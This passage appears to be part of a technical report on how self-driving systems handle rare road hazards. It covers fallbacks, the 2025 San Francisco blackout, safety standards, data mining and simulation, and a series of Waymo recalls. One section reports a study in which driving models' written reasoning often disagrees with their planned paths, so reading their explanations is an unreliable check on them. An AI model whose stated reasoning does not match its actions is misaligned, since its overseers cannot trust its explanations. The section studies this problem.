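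Even a 5% false alarm rate is high. At ten checks a second, it produces one false alarm every two seconds on average. If each alarm starts a query that takes three seconds, the car will spend most of its time driving cautiously while it waits for answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the system could learn from the larger model's assessments, so that it stops raising alarms about the same harmless things.

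The drone experiments also had an easier fallback than a car has. The physical drone could hover in a holding zone until it could land, but a car in the middle lane of a motorway has no equivalent option.

### Slowing, stopping and asking for help

The simplest fallback is to slow down. If a car can reliably detect an obstacle at distance D, reacts in t seconds and brakes at a, it can stop in time if

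vt + v² / 2a ≤ D

A car that reacts in half a second, brakes at 5 m/s² and detects a crate at 30 metres can travel at up to 54 km/h and still stop before reaching it. If rain halves the detection distance to 15 metres, the limit falls to 36 km/h. At 110 km/h, the car needs to detect the crate from about 109 metres away, which is much harder for any sensor. Slowing down also gives the perception system more frames to work with and remote staff more time to answer.

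If slowing isn't enough, the car can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre and stop. The best place to stop depends on the problem. A car with a failing sensor might continue to a car park, one that has lost its main camera might stop on the hard shoulder, and one that may have hit a person, like the Cruise robotaxi, should stay where it is. An unidentified object makes the choice harder because the software may be unable to classify the problem.

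Remote staff can also advise a car that has stopped or slowed. At Waymo, they respond to requests from the car about unusual situations, but the software still does the driving. This works well for a blocked street, where the car can wait, but is of little use for a crate 30 metres ahead, which a car at 50 km/h reaches in about two seconds.

A company can also narrow the operational design domain, so that its cars avoid certain roads or conditions. Waymo did so in November 2026, when it paused all its freeway driving in the United States after a ban in California, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Narrowing the domain only helps with weaknesses that someone has already noticed.

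### Weighing false alarms against misses

Stopping for everything unfamiliar isn't safe either. On a fast road, a car that brakes hard for a plastic bag could cause a crash behind it. Let p be the probability that the obstacle is real and dangerous, C_m the cost of ignoring a real one and C_f the cost of a needless stop. Braking has the lower expected cost if

p > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

Suppose hitting a real obstacle does 1,000 units of harm. On a quiet street with nobody behind, a needless stop might do 1 unit, so the car should brake if the probability that the obstacle is real is above about 0.1%. With a lorry close behind on a motorway, a needless stop might do 50 units, and the threshold rises to nearly 5%.

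When anomalies are very rare, a detector may be right only about once in 1,050 alarms, or just under 0.1% of the time, so one alarm wouldn't justify a full stop even on the quiet street. But easing off the accelerator carries a much smaller penalty. If that penalty is 0.01 units and easing off gives the car time to check and avoid the collision, it is worthwhile for any p above 0.001%.

The penalties in this calculation are invented, and people will disagree about the real ones. The calculation still supports a graded response, in which the car slows slightly on weak evidence and brakes hard only when several frames or sensors agree. Uber's action suppression in Tempe was a much cruder way to limit false alarms.

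### The San Francisco power cut

Fallbacks can fail when many cars need them at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes asks remote staff to confirm that it should cross, then waits for the answer.

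The software could therefore handle each dark signal. The shift was in how often the cars met one. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

Waymo (2026) gave a more detailed account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. The first traffic signals failed around noon without causing the cars notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level, and staff took longer to respond. Some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion. The filing does not give the number of requests.

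At 5:46 p.m., the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one of the company's cars was blocking a fire engine headed to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026). Waymo suspended service about nine minutes later and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still off.

In the filing, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car couldn't proceed without outside help. It cautioned that some were due to ordinary traffic, and that staff can't always tell afterwards whether the help was needed. In more than 96% of the stops, the car ended up driving on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it.

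SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but only 829 cars were in the area, so many must have stopped more than once. It also counts at least 63 manual retrievals, which matches the remaining 4% in Waymo's filing. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* describes the 63 as cars stopped in junctions, which is probably a mistake, since Waymo's retrievals included cars parked out of traffic.

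The location of the blocked junctions may matter more than their number. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

Waymo has about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time, around half of them in the Philippines, as Thubron reports in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*. With a fleet of more than 2,500 cars, that is about one person for every 36 cars, which is plenty if the cars need help at different times. Suppose each of the 829 cars needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average, about eight need it at once, and hardly ever more than 20. If a power cut raises the share to 10%, about 83 need help at once, which is more than the entire staff can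 handle even if no other city needs them.

The delays can also cause more delays, because waiting cars block the street. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff who treat each request separately may not realise that one car has to move before the others can.

Sources differ on the cause. CBS News reports that the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed, whereas Waymo's filing attributes the delays to the number of requests and doesn't mention a loss of connection. Both could have contributed. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software fault in the cars. That seems right about the cars' perception, but their software also contained the rule to ask and wait, so it is hard to separate the management failure from a software fault.

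Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a whole region as having a power cut, so cars there ask for confirmation less often. This removes that bottleneck, but it also gives the cars less human supervision when the streets are unusually chaotic.

Waymo's cars were again involved in gridlock during San Francisco's celebrations on 4 July 2026. The mayor then asked for statewide standards for robotaxis during emergencies and major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, had already called for rules on backup remote staff, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

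### What the safety standards ask for

Two standards deal with hazards that developers haven't identified. The first, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which it defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards due to functional insufficiencies. A system can therefore be unsafe under the standard even if no part of it is broken.

An insufficiency can lie in a system's specification or in its performance. The Tempe crash involved both. The specification included no goal for people crossing between junctions, and the system kept changing its label for the pedestrian.

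The standard sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers try to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and to discover unknown ones so they can address those too. According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, the aim is to prove that the system behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet further unsafe ones.

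The required documents include test results for unknown hazardous scenarios and an evaluation of the remaining risk, according to the standard's contents list (ISO, 2022). A separate clause covers observation after release and a process for resolving any problems found. The standard's 2019 predecessor also had an annex on acceptable false alarm rates in automatic emergency braking (ISO, 2019).

Companies have to turn "sufficiently unlikely" into a number. *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (2022) distinguishes the acceptance criterion, which defines how much risk may remain, from the validation target, which is the amount of testing needed to show that the system meets it. If hazardous events occur at a rate of λ per mile, the probability of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below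 λ, a company needs about

n = 3 / λ

miles without an event. For a limit of one event in 10 million miles, this means 30 million miles. If one event occurs during the test, the target rises to about 47 million.

The calculation assumes that the test miles represent future driving and that the software stays the same. Waymo had more than 100 million driverless miles before the power cut, but those miles, driven by separate cars on ordinary days, gave little information about what hundreds of its cars would do when signals failed across a third of a city at the same time.

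ISO 21448 is open to interpretation on how much of this calculation it requires. *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, 2023) examines what kind of numerical validation the standard requires or only suggests, and offers improvements to its terms and validation guidance.

UL 4600, an American standard that Koopman helped to write, requires developers to make a safety case. This is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. The standard lists hazards and common mistakes that developers have to consider, but it doesn't prescribe particular tests or a maximum crash rate. An independent assessor checks the argument. This approach suits a field where methods change quickly, but it makes the result depend heavily on how hard the assessor looks for gaps.

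For unknown hazards, UL 4600 relies partly on safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds on the road. For example, if a company claims that remote staff answer nearly all requests within ten seconds, it can measure the delays and treat a breach as evidence against its safety argument. This indicator could have given an early warning on the evening of the power cut, if someone had been responsible for acting on it.

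Koopman told Cyprus Mail that after such a poor response to a blackout, regulators should require some proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Fleet mileage is unlikely to provide it. A company would need drills and simulations in which signals, mobile networks and roads fail together while hundreds of cars need help at once.

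## Can targeted data, simulation and pretrained models cover the tail?

Slowing down for an unfamiliar object limits the harm, but the object will be just as unfamiliar to the next car. Developers therefore also try to reduce the number of scenes that are new to the model. They search their recordings for rare cases, generate cases that nobody recorded, and build on networks pretrained on web images and text.

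### Finding rare scenes in the recordings

A large fleet records far more video than people can label, so software has to choose what to keep. Some of this can happen in the car, using triggers, which are rules that save a clip when, for example, the driver brakes hard or steers away from the model's planned path. Suppose a fleet drives 30 million miles a day, encounters a fallen rider once every 10 million miles, and brakes hard once every 500 miles. A hard-braking trigger would save 60,000 clips a day, and at most about three of them would show a fallen rider. It would miss any rider whom the driver saw early and passed without braking hard.

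A vision-language model, which learns from images and text as CLIP does, can narrow the search by matching clips to a written description. In 2022 Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, claimed that this kind of text search could pull thousands of results from 200 petabytes of driving data within seconds, even for extremely rare conditions. A fast search can still miss many relevant clips, as Embacher and colleagues found with rare objects.

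Active learning selects clips to label without needing a description of what to look for. The current model runs on unlabelled clips, and people label the ones where it is least certain or where several networks disagree. This focuses labelling on difficult scenes, but it misses errors that all the networks share, such as treating strollers as background.

*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that the robotaxi developer Motional and the University of California, Los Angeles, built with a search of this kind. Google's Gemini model rated the difficulty of each clip from 1 to 10 using the front camera. Human reviewers then checked the clips that scored at least 5 and confirmed about 82% of them as long-tail scenes. A clip with an unusual object qualified only if the object made the car brake, yield, stop or change lanes.

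Kannan (2026) says in *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning* that Motional selected the resulting 105 hours from 10,000 hours of human driving. That is about 1%, far more than the 0.03% of miles that Waymo kept, partly because Motional's engineers had already filtered the logs. The 82% means that most of the flagged clips were useful, but it doesn't measure how many useful clips scored below 5. The rule about behaviour would also exclude a hazard that the human driver never noticed.

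### How Mobileye's scenario boosting works

Mobileye's method, scenario boosting, starts from the model's failures and changes the training objective. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua proposed it in May 2026.

Suppose a million training examples include 50 fallen riders and 100 cyclists at dusk, and one of the cyclists is mislabelled. The model's loss averages 3 on the fallen riders, and is 12 on the mislabelled cyclist and 0.01 on each of the remaining examples.

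| Quantity to minimise | Value | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all examples | 0.0102 | Almost entirely ordinary driving |
| Worst single example | 12 | The mislabelled cyclist |
| Worst average within a scenario | 3 | The fallen riders |

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, to which the riders contribute only 1.5%. Classical boosting, an older technique that repeatedly gives more weight to the examples a model gets wrong, targets the worst single example. *Minimizing the Maximal Loss* (Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler, 2016) examined that goal. In a dataset with labelling errors, training to reduce the worst loss would concentrate on the mislabelled frame.

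Scenario boosting averages the loss within each named scenario and then targets the worst average:

min over θ of max over s in S of E[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from G(s)

S is the set of scenarios, and G(s) is a source of variations on scenario s. The cyclists at dusk average only 0.13, so the labelling error hardly matters, and the fallen riders get the attention.

The formula assumes that somebody has a list of scenarios. Mobileye's tool for producing one is Meteor, an agent built on a vision-language model. It works in a loop:

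1. A vision-language model writes about 120 words on each recorded clip and scores it for visibility, rarity and complexity. This makes millions of hours of driving searchable.
2. Meteor examines the driving model's failures on the training set and proposes a cause. In one of Mobileye's examples, the model seems to need a visible head, torso and legs before it detects a person.
3. Meteor writes search queries for similar cases, such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood".
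4. It retrieves matching clips and runs the driving model on them. If the loss is significantly worse than average, Meteor accepts the proposed cause.
5. If there are too few real clips, a second tool generates more. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) calls this tool Genario and describes how it varies the light, weather, road layout and position of the obstacle.
6. The driving model trains on the collected examples, and the search starts again.

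### Is the tail enumerable?

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conclude that the tail is huge but "enumerable once you have the right semantic tools to point at it". That holds only if someone or something notices each failure and then names it.

Meteor flags a failure when the loss, which compares the model's output with a label, is high. If the labelling software also missed the fallen rider, the model's empty output matches the label, so the loss is low and Meteor does not flag the failure. Human reviewers or a comparison with lidar could catch some of these errors, but the loop as described starts with failures where the model's output differs from the label.

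Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define a reproducible error as a scenario that the agent can name, which makes the claim partly true by definition. But a network might fail repeatedly on some mixture of texture, distance and glare that has no convenient name.

Mobileye also excludes what it calls black swans, combinations of rare conditions that are essentially unrepeatable. Leaving any one of them out of training is reasonable, but together they could be common, and a car still has to respond safely to them.

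Some scenarios have a high loss because nobody could predict the outcome, such as whether a child will run out from behind a parked car. If one of these has the highest average loss, the objective keeps training focused on it instead of on scenarios that could improve. Engineers could compare each scenario's loss with the lowest loss achievable, but they would first have to estimate that minimum.

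Even a long list of failure scenarios can be far from complete, and we can use the Good-Turing estimate to check. Suppose Meteor assigns 1,000 independent failures to scenarios, and 300 of them belong to scenarios that came up only once. The estimated chance that the next failure belongs to a new scenario is then 30%. If this figure fell towards zero over months of driving in new places, the tail would appear enumerable for practical purposes.

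Mobileye has not published such a count, and its posts on Meteor include no measured results. There seems to be no independent test of the tool. The closest academic work is *VILTA* (2026), in which a vision-language model creates difficult scenarios while a driving model trains. *VILTA* reports safer driving, especially in long-tail events. Because it uses a different system, it supports the general idea more than Mobileye's claim.

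### Generating scenes that nobody recorded

Search can only find what a fleet has filmed. Simulation can add the rest, and the simplest way is to write the scenes by hand. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds up to eight scripted road users to recorded scenes and gives each one instructions in plain language. Its designers had to think of each of the more than 50 scenario types themselves, and these test collisions as well as decisions such as whether to honk or whether to obey a traffic officer.

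An older method searches for dangerous behaviour automatically. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained simulated vehicles to challenge the car under test. They removed the uneventful moments from the training data, so the network learned only from the critical ones. The method made safety tests 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. It finds rare manoeuvres by familiar vehicles, such as a badly timed cut-in, but it can't introduce objects that the simulator lacks, such as a mattress.

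A world model, a network that generates what the sensors would record next, is less restricted. In February, Waymo (2026) announced one built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. Waymo's published examples include a tornado, light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. A Waymo spokeswoman told Transport Topics that the model lets the company explore situations its fleet never directly observed.

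A generator also has a training distribution, so one that learned mainly from ordinary traffic might simulate fallen riders poorly. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, Waymo's answer is that Genie 3 learned from a huge and varied collection of videos. Further training taught the model to produce lidar data for Waymo's sensors.

This answer is more convincing for cameras than for lidar. Plenty of web videos show flooded streets, but they contain no lidar readings, and Waymo's fleet has probably recorded few floods. A generator that learned from dry streets might put a solid surface where real water would leave a gap in the lidar data, and a perception model trained on the result could miss real floods.

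Developers can test whether a generator's rare scenes are faithful by keeping all recordings of one rare event out of its training, generating that event, and comparing how the driving model does on the real and generated versions. The Decoder notes that Waymo's announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations, so outsiders can't yet judge how faithful its rare scenes are.

### What generated data adds in a driving test

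*OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most direct evidence on whether generated data improves driving. The method takes real video of an event from a front camera, such as a dashcam, and generates only what side and rear cameras would have recorded. Developers can then use the video to train a model that takes input from several cameras.

They gave extra training to Alpamayo R1, a driving model from NVIDIA, and tested it in closed-loop simulations of rare events.

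| Extra training | Driving score | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 random examples | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| Random examples, plus rare clips with generated side views | 0.748 | 0% |
| Random examples, plus rare clips with real side views | 0.764 | 0% |
| Random examples, plus generated views for both the rare clips and Waymo's long-tail clips | 0.748 | 5.6% |

The headline result improves from 0.534 to 0.748, but random driving data accounts for 85% of that gain. Rare clips with generated views add the remaining 0.032, two thirds of the gain from the same kind of clips with real views.

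The collision figures are weak evidence. The paper describes 53 events with two runs each, but its percentages suggest only about 18 runs per model. With 18 runs, the drop from 11.1% to 0% is a difference of two collisions. Even if the two training sets were equally good, both collisions would occur in the random-data group about a quarter of the time by chance.

On scenes absent from the generator's training, the generated views were inaccurate, with a typical pixel error of about a quarter of the full brightness range, judging by the reported signal-to-noise ratios. But they were much more consistent across cameras than views from earlier methods. About 82% of matching points between views obeyed the cameras' geometry, against 19% for the next best method. A front camera can't record a cyclist who approaches from the side, so the generator has to fill in the side view without that information.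 Generated views may therefore be good enough to show a model the layout of a scene but still misrepresent a hazard outside the original picture.

Adding Waymo's clips did not raise the average score. The score for uncommon vehicles rose from 0.717 to 0.765, but the score for complex intersections fell from 0.747 to 0.699. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to a mismatch in the data. NVIDIA's rare clips include 62 examples of a worker or police officer directing traffic, and the added Waymo clips include none. Long-tail data from one source can therefore lack the rare scenes that another test contains.

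### What web-scale pretraining might contribute

A vision-language-action model starts as a vision-language model and then learns to output driving actions. It typically turns camera images into vectors, combines them with a route instruction, and produces a path. Many write out their reasoning before producing the path.

Pretraining on web images and text is meant to give the model knowledge that driving data lacks. A company's recordings may contain no mattress in the lane, but the web has many pictures of mattresses, with text that relates them to other bulky objects. If pretraining gives a mattress features similar to those of a large box, a few recordings of drivers steering round boxes might teach the model to steer round a mattress. *SteerVLA* (2026) argues that pretraining can also supply common sense and unwritten social rules, which a model can't easily learn from the immediate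 view of the road.

Early results were encouraging. Rowe and colleagues (2025) built Poutine on a three-billion-parameter vision-language model and trained it on 83 hours of ordinary driving and 11 hours of Waymo's rare scenes. It won Waymo's 2025 challenge with a score of 7.99. Closed-loop tests give more reason for doubt. On simulated rare cases such as animal crossings and fully blocked roads, *BLUE* (2026) completed 59% of its drives successfully, compared with 55% for the model it was based on.

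General knowledge also doesn't supply accurate distances. Huang and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 69% of multiple-choice questions about the geometry of a driving scene, but gave accurate coordinates for objects only 2.4% of the time. A much smaller model reached 92% and 46% after training on their driving data. A planner needs an object's position as well as its identity, for example that a mattress is 30 metres ahead and half a metre left of centre.

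### Models that don't follow their own reasoning

If a driving model applies its pretrained knowledge through written reasoning, the path it chooses should match that reasoning. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, tested this on KITScenes LongTail, a set of 1,000 scenarios they recorded over two years. The scenarios include accidents, roadworks, bad weather, night driving and overtaking at more than 100 km/h.

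Each planned path gets up to 10 points for resembling an expert's. A path at the wrong speed gets up to 7, and one that ignores the route instruction gets up to 4. A path that leaves the road gets 1, and one that crashes gets 0. The table also shows how often all the actions in a model's written reasoning matched its path.

| Model | Writes out reasoning? | Path score | Score with reasoning removed | Full match between text and path |
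|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | No | 3.29 | – | – |
| DMAD | No | 3.52 | – | – |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 3.13 | 3.30 | 29% |
| OneVL | Yes | 3.91 | 3.85 | 39% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Yes | 4.69 | 4.81 | 16% |
| Alpamayo 2 | Yes | 5.06 | 5.10 | 14% |

Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalise better to rare scenes. Reasoning models earned the three best scores, but a fourth, AutoVLA, did worse than both of the standard end-to-end models. The models also differ in their training data and design. When the researchers removed the reasoning, scores barely changed, and three of the four models did slightly better. Alpamayo's lead so probably comes from its training or design rather than from the text it writes while driving.

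For all ten models in the main comparison, including general-purpose ones such as Gemini and Claude, the text and the path disagreed in 50% to 97% of scenarios. In one of the paper's examples, a model writes that it will slow down and steer left around a closure, but its path goes straight on at the same speed.

The measure is strict, because a scenario counts as a match only if all four steering and acceleration actions agree. For Alpamayo 2, 56% of the individual actions matched. If matches were independent, all four would agree only about 10% of the time, so the 14% is low partly because of this strict rule. But 56% is a poor match rate for text that is supposed to explain what the car will do.

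Wagner and colleagues then used a simple model of vehicle motion to convert the actions described in each model's text into a path. Eight of the ten models scored higher with these paths than with the ones they had produced directly, so their text contained better plans. The two Alpamayo models scored lower, with Alpamayo 2 falling from 5.06 to 4.69.

Reading a car's explanations may therefore be an unreliable way to check it. The best planner might write that it is stopping for a fallen rider while its planned path goes straight ahead. Even when the car does stop, the text might have played no part in causing it to. The tests were open-loop, so they don't show how often such a mismatch would lead to a crash.

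### Reasoning as a training aid

Written explanations may be more useful during training than on the road. The nuReasoning dataset has 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each, with annotations that describe where things are, why the driver acted as they did, and what could have gone wrong with other actions. Huang and colleagues trained their model, nuVLA, with and without these annotations and turned off its written reasoning for the test.

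| Model | Planning score | Avoiding at-fault collisions | Staying on the drivable area | Similarity to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5, not trained on this dataset | 50.5 | 90.3 | 86.1 | 33.8 |
| DiffusionDrive | 57.9 | 90.2 | 88.3 | 52.0 |
| nuVLA, trained on paths only | 65.0 | 94.9 | 92.1 | 55.2 |
| nuVLA, trained on paths and all annotations | 73.1 | 96.3 | 96.3 | 62.2 |

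The comparison between the two nuVLA versions is the most informative because they share the same design, clips and training procedure. The annotations raised the overall score by 8 points and improved both safety measures. In a separate comparison, a version that wrote out its reasoning before planning scored slightly lower than one that didn't, 70.2 against 70.9, and took 1.7 seconds instead of 0.2. At 50 km/h, the car would travel 24 metres in 1.7 seconds, compared with 3 metres in 0.2 seconds.

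Alpamayo lost most of its points for driving unlike Motional's drivers. It avoided collisions about as well as DiffusionDrive, which had trained on this dataset, so its low score is weaker evidence about safety than it seems. Pretraining evidently doesn't remove the shift from one company's data to another's, but some of the gap in scores comes from driving style.

A model trained on rare scenes can also do worse on general driving. On a benchmark of more general driving, nuVLA scored 82.0 after training on that benchmark's own data and 72.7 after training on nuReasoning. Differences in sensors may explain part of the gap, but it is a reason not to train on rare scenes alone. The nuReasoning tests, like the KITScenes tests, are open-loop.

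### More data or better-chosen data?

The case for scale is that a bigger fleet records more rare scenes. Ten times as many cars will film about ten times as many fallen riders, including versions that no engineer would think to search for or generate. A larger model can also learn more from the same recordings. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are betting on end-to-end networks that they say can reason like people.

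The case against relying on scale alone is that most new recordings show scenes the model already handles. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua hold that scale is necessary but too slow. They have preferred a structured system since at least 2016, when their paper *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* described cases where end-to-end training needs exponentially more examples than training separate, meaningful components.

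Waymo is sceptical of a purely end-to-end approach. Axios reports that Waymo tried the same tools as its rivals and decided they were not enough for safety. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo calls combining several types of sensor indispensable and describes the attempt to turn driver assistance into full autonomy as a "false summit". Electrek interprets this as a criticism of Tesla in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving*. Kannan, a vice president at Motional, thinks it is impossible to write a rule for every edge case but warns that some end-to-end systems lack the safeguards needed to remove the driver.

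Each of these views suits the company that holds it. Tesla can collect data from its customers' cars, and Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end systems. NVIDIA supplies both chips and driving models, and its staff helped to write *OpenLongTail*. Waymo has a long record of driverless miles, and its cars use several kinds of sensor. Motional promotes its own dataset. Mobileye sells driving systems and, according to its *Autonomous Driving*, announced plans for its own robotaxi business three weeks after presenting Meteor.

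Academic results give some support to the sceptics. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) turned dashcam videos of roadworks in 17 American cities into closed-loop simulations. Each planner received the correct positions of all objects, so perception errors did not affect the scores. Three learned planners, trained on a million ordinary scenarios, scored between 17.7 and 32.7 out of 100. A planner based on hand-written rules scored 53.0, and one that combined learning with rules scored 57.5.

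Even after training on a million scenarios, the learned planners did not follow a temporary lane between cones. The rule-based planner wasn't a solution either. It drove very cautiously, and all the planners struggled with the lane changes that roadworks require. The learned planners were also much smaller than the largest pretrained models, so the result doesn't rule out that larger models would do better.

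More data and better selection partly go together, because a search finds more rare scenes in a larger dataset. Deciding how to divide a training budget between rare and ordinary scenes is harder. When Huang and colleagues limited roadworks to 20% of their training clips, nuVLA's score fell from 73.1 to 68.1, but the limit also reduced the total amount of data, so either change could have caused the drop.

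A clearer test would train one copy of a model on randomly chosen clips and another on the same number of clips found by search, then have both drive through rare scenes recorded later. Zheng and colleagues' experiment with two difficult scenario types comes close, but it was open-loop and covered only scenario types they had already identified.

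## What does the record of driverless fleets show?

A driverless fleet has to handle whatever is on the road, including scenes that nobody chose to put in a simulation or open-loop test. Waymo's record is the most informative because the company runs the largest such fleet in the United States. American law also requires manufacturers to report safety defects to NHTSA, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, even if they have already fixed them, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*.

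### Eight recalls

Waymo owns its whole fleet, so it carries out these recalls by sending the cars new software or limiting where they can drive, without bringing them to a workshop. The June 2026 recall was the company's sixth, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*, and Waymo filed two more that November.

The first recall, in February 2024, followed two crashes in Phoenix the previous December. A tow truck was pulling a pickup at an angle, so the pickup wasn't facing the way it was moving. Two Waymo cars hit the pickup within minutes of each other. Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's motion. Tow trucks and pickups are both familiar objects, so the difficulty was in their arrangement. According to EVMagz, earlier software updates also dealt with low-speed collisions with telephone poles.

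| Recall | Vehicles | What some of the cars did | Known consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit chains, gates and similar barriers | At least 7 low-speed crashes, no injuries |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on before a school bus had withdrawn its stop signals | 12 citations, no collisions |
| April 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for floodwater but did not stop | Loss of one empty car to the water |
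| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | 13 entries |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 11 entries, no collisions |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Moved off against a police officer's signal | One collision |

The vehicle counts include every car with the affected software, and far fewer showed the fault. The November count of 4,488 comes from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gives 3,871, which may repeat the June figure.

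### School buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. NHTSA began investigating in October 2025 after a media report about a Waymo car. NHTSA told the company that the car had approached from a side street and passed in front of a stopped bus. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the Austin school district listed 19 such instances in a November letter.

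In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo wrote and NHTSA published, Waymo explained that the cars had correctly stopped or were stopping for the bus. But a software feature was meant to keep each car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. When it detected a possible blockage, it moved the car on, even though the bus's stop arm was still out.

That feature had existed for some time without causing this problem. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. During some encounters with school buses, the new predictions caused the software to classify the car as being in the way. The distributional shift occurred inside the software, where one component began to send another a different mix of inputs, even though nothing on the road had changed.

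Waymo noticed that incidents were rising and updated the cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy worked, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The Machine Record also reports that most of the known incidents happened after 17 November 2025.

The violations continued after the update, but the update may still have reduced their rate. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. If incidents had continued at a constant rate, about 85% of them would have come after the fix. The fleet also grew, while school holidays reduced the number of buses. To judge the fix, investigators need the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus.

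### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio detected floodwater that might be impassable on a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept the car away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. Lidar and cameras can have trouble detecting water on a road, but that was not the main problem in this case.

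Slowing down is a sensible response to a puddle, and the sensors may not have been able to measure how deep the water was. But the car drove on without determining the depth. Slowing for something unfamiliar is useful only if it gives the system time to collect more information or stop.

Waymo immediately responded by using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads, which didn't require the software to get better at judging water. This was apparently not enough. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May after its cars had entered flooded streets.

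### How cars got into freeway construction zones

In April 2024, a driverless Waymo car pulled over in a coned-off area near a Highway 101 ramp in San Francisco, and other Waymo cars and several human drivers followed it into the closed road. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) reports that the first car could not choose another route because the only way on was the freeway, where Waymo still required a human driver at the time. It took up to half an hour to clear all six Waymo cars.

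Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reported that Waymo already knew construction and police activity can be different on freeways.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars' trips in Phoenix go past ramp closure signs into construction zones |
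| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software, and begins to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
| 29 July | Freeway rides for the public return, starting in Phoenix |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
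| 17 November | The order becomes public, and Waymo announces a nationwide freeway pause |
| 19 November | Waymo files its recalls over closed lanes and hand signals |

The April to June entries come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). CBT News reports eight events for 19 April, but the filing lists five, which is consistent with TNW's total of 13.

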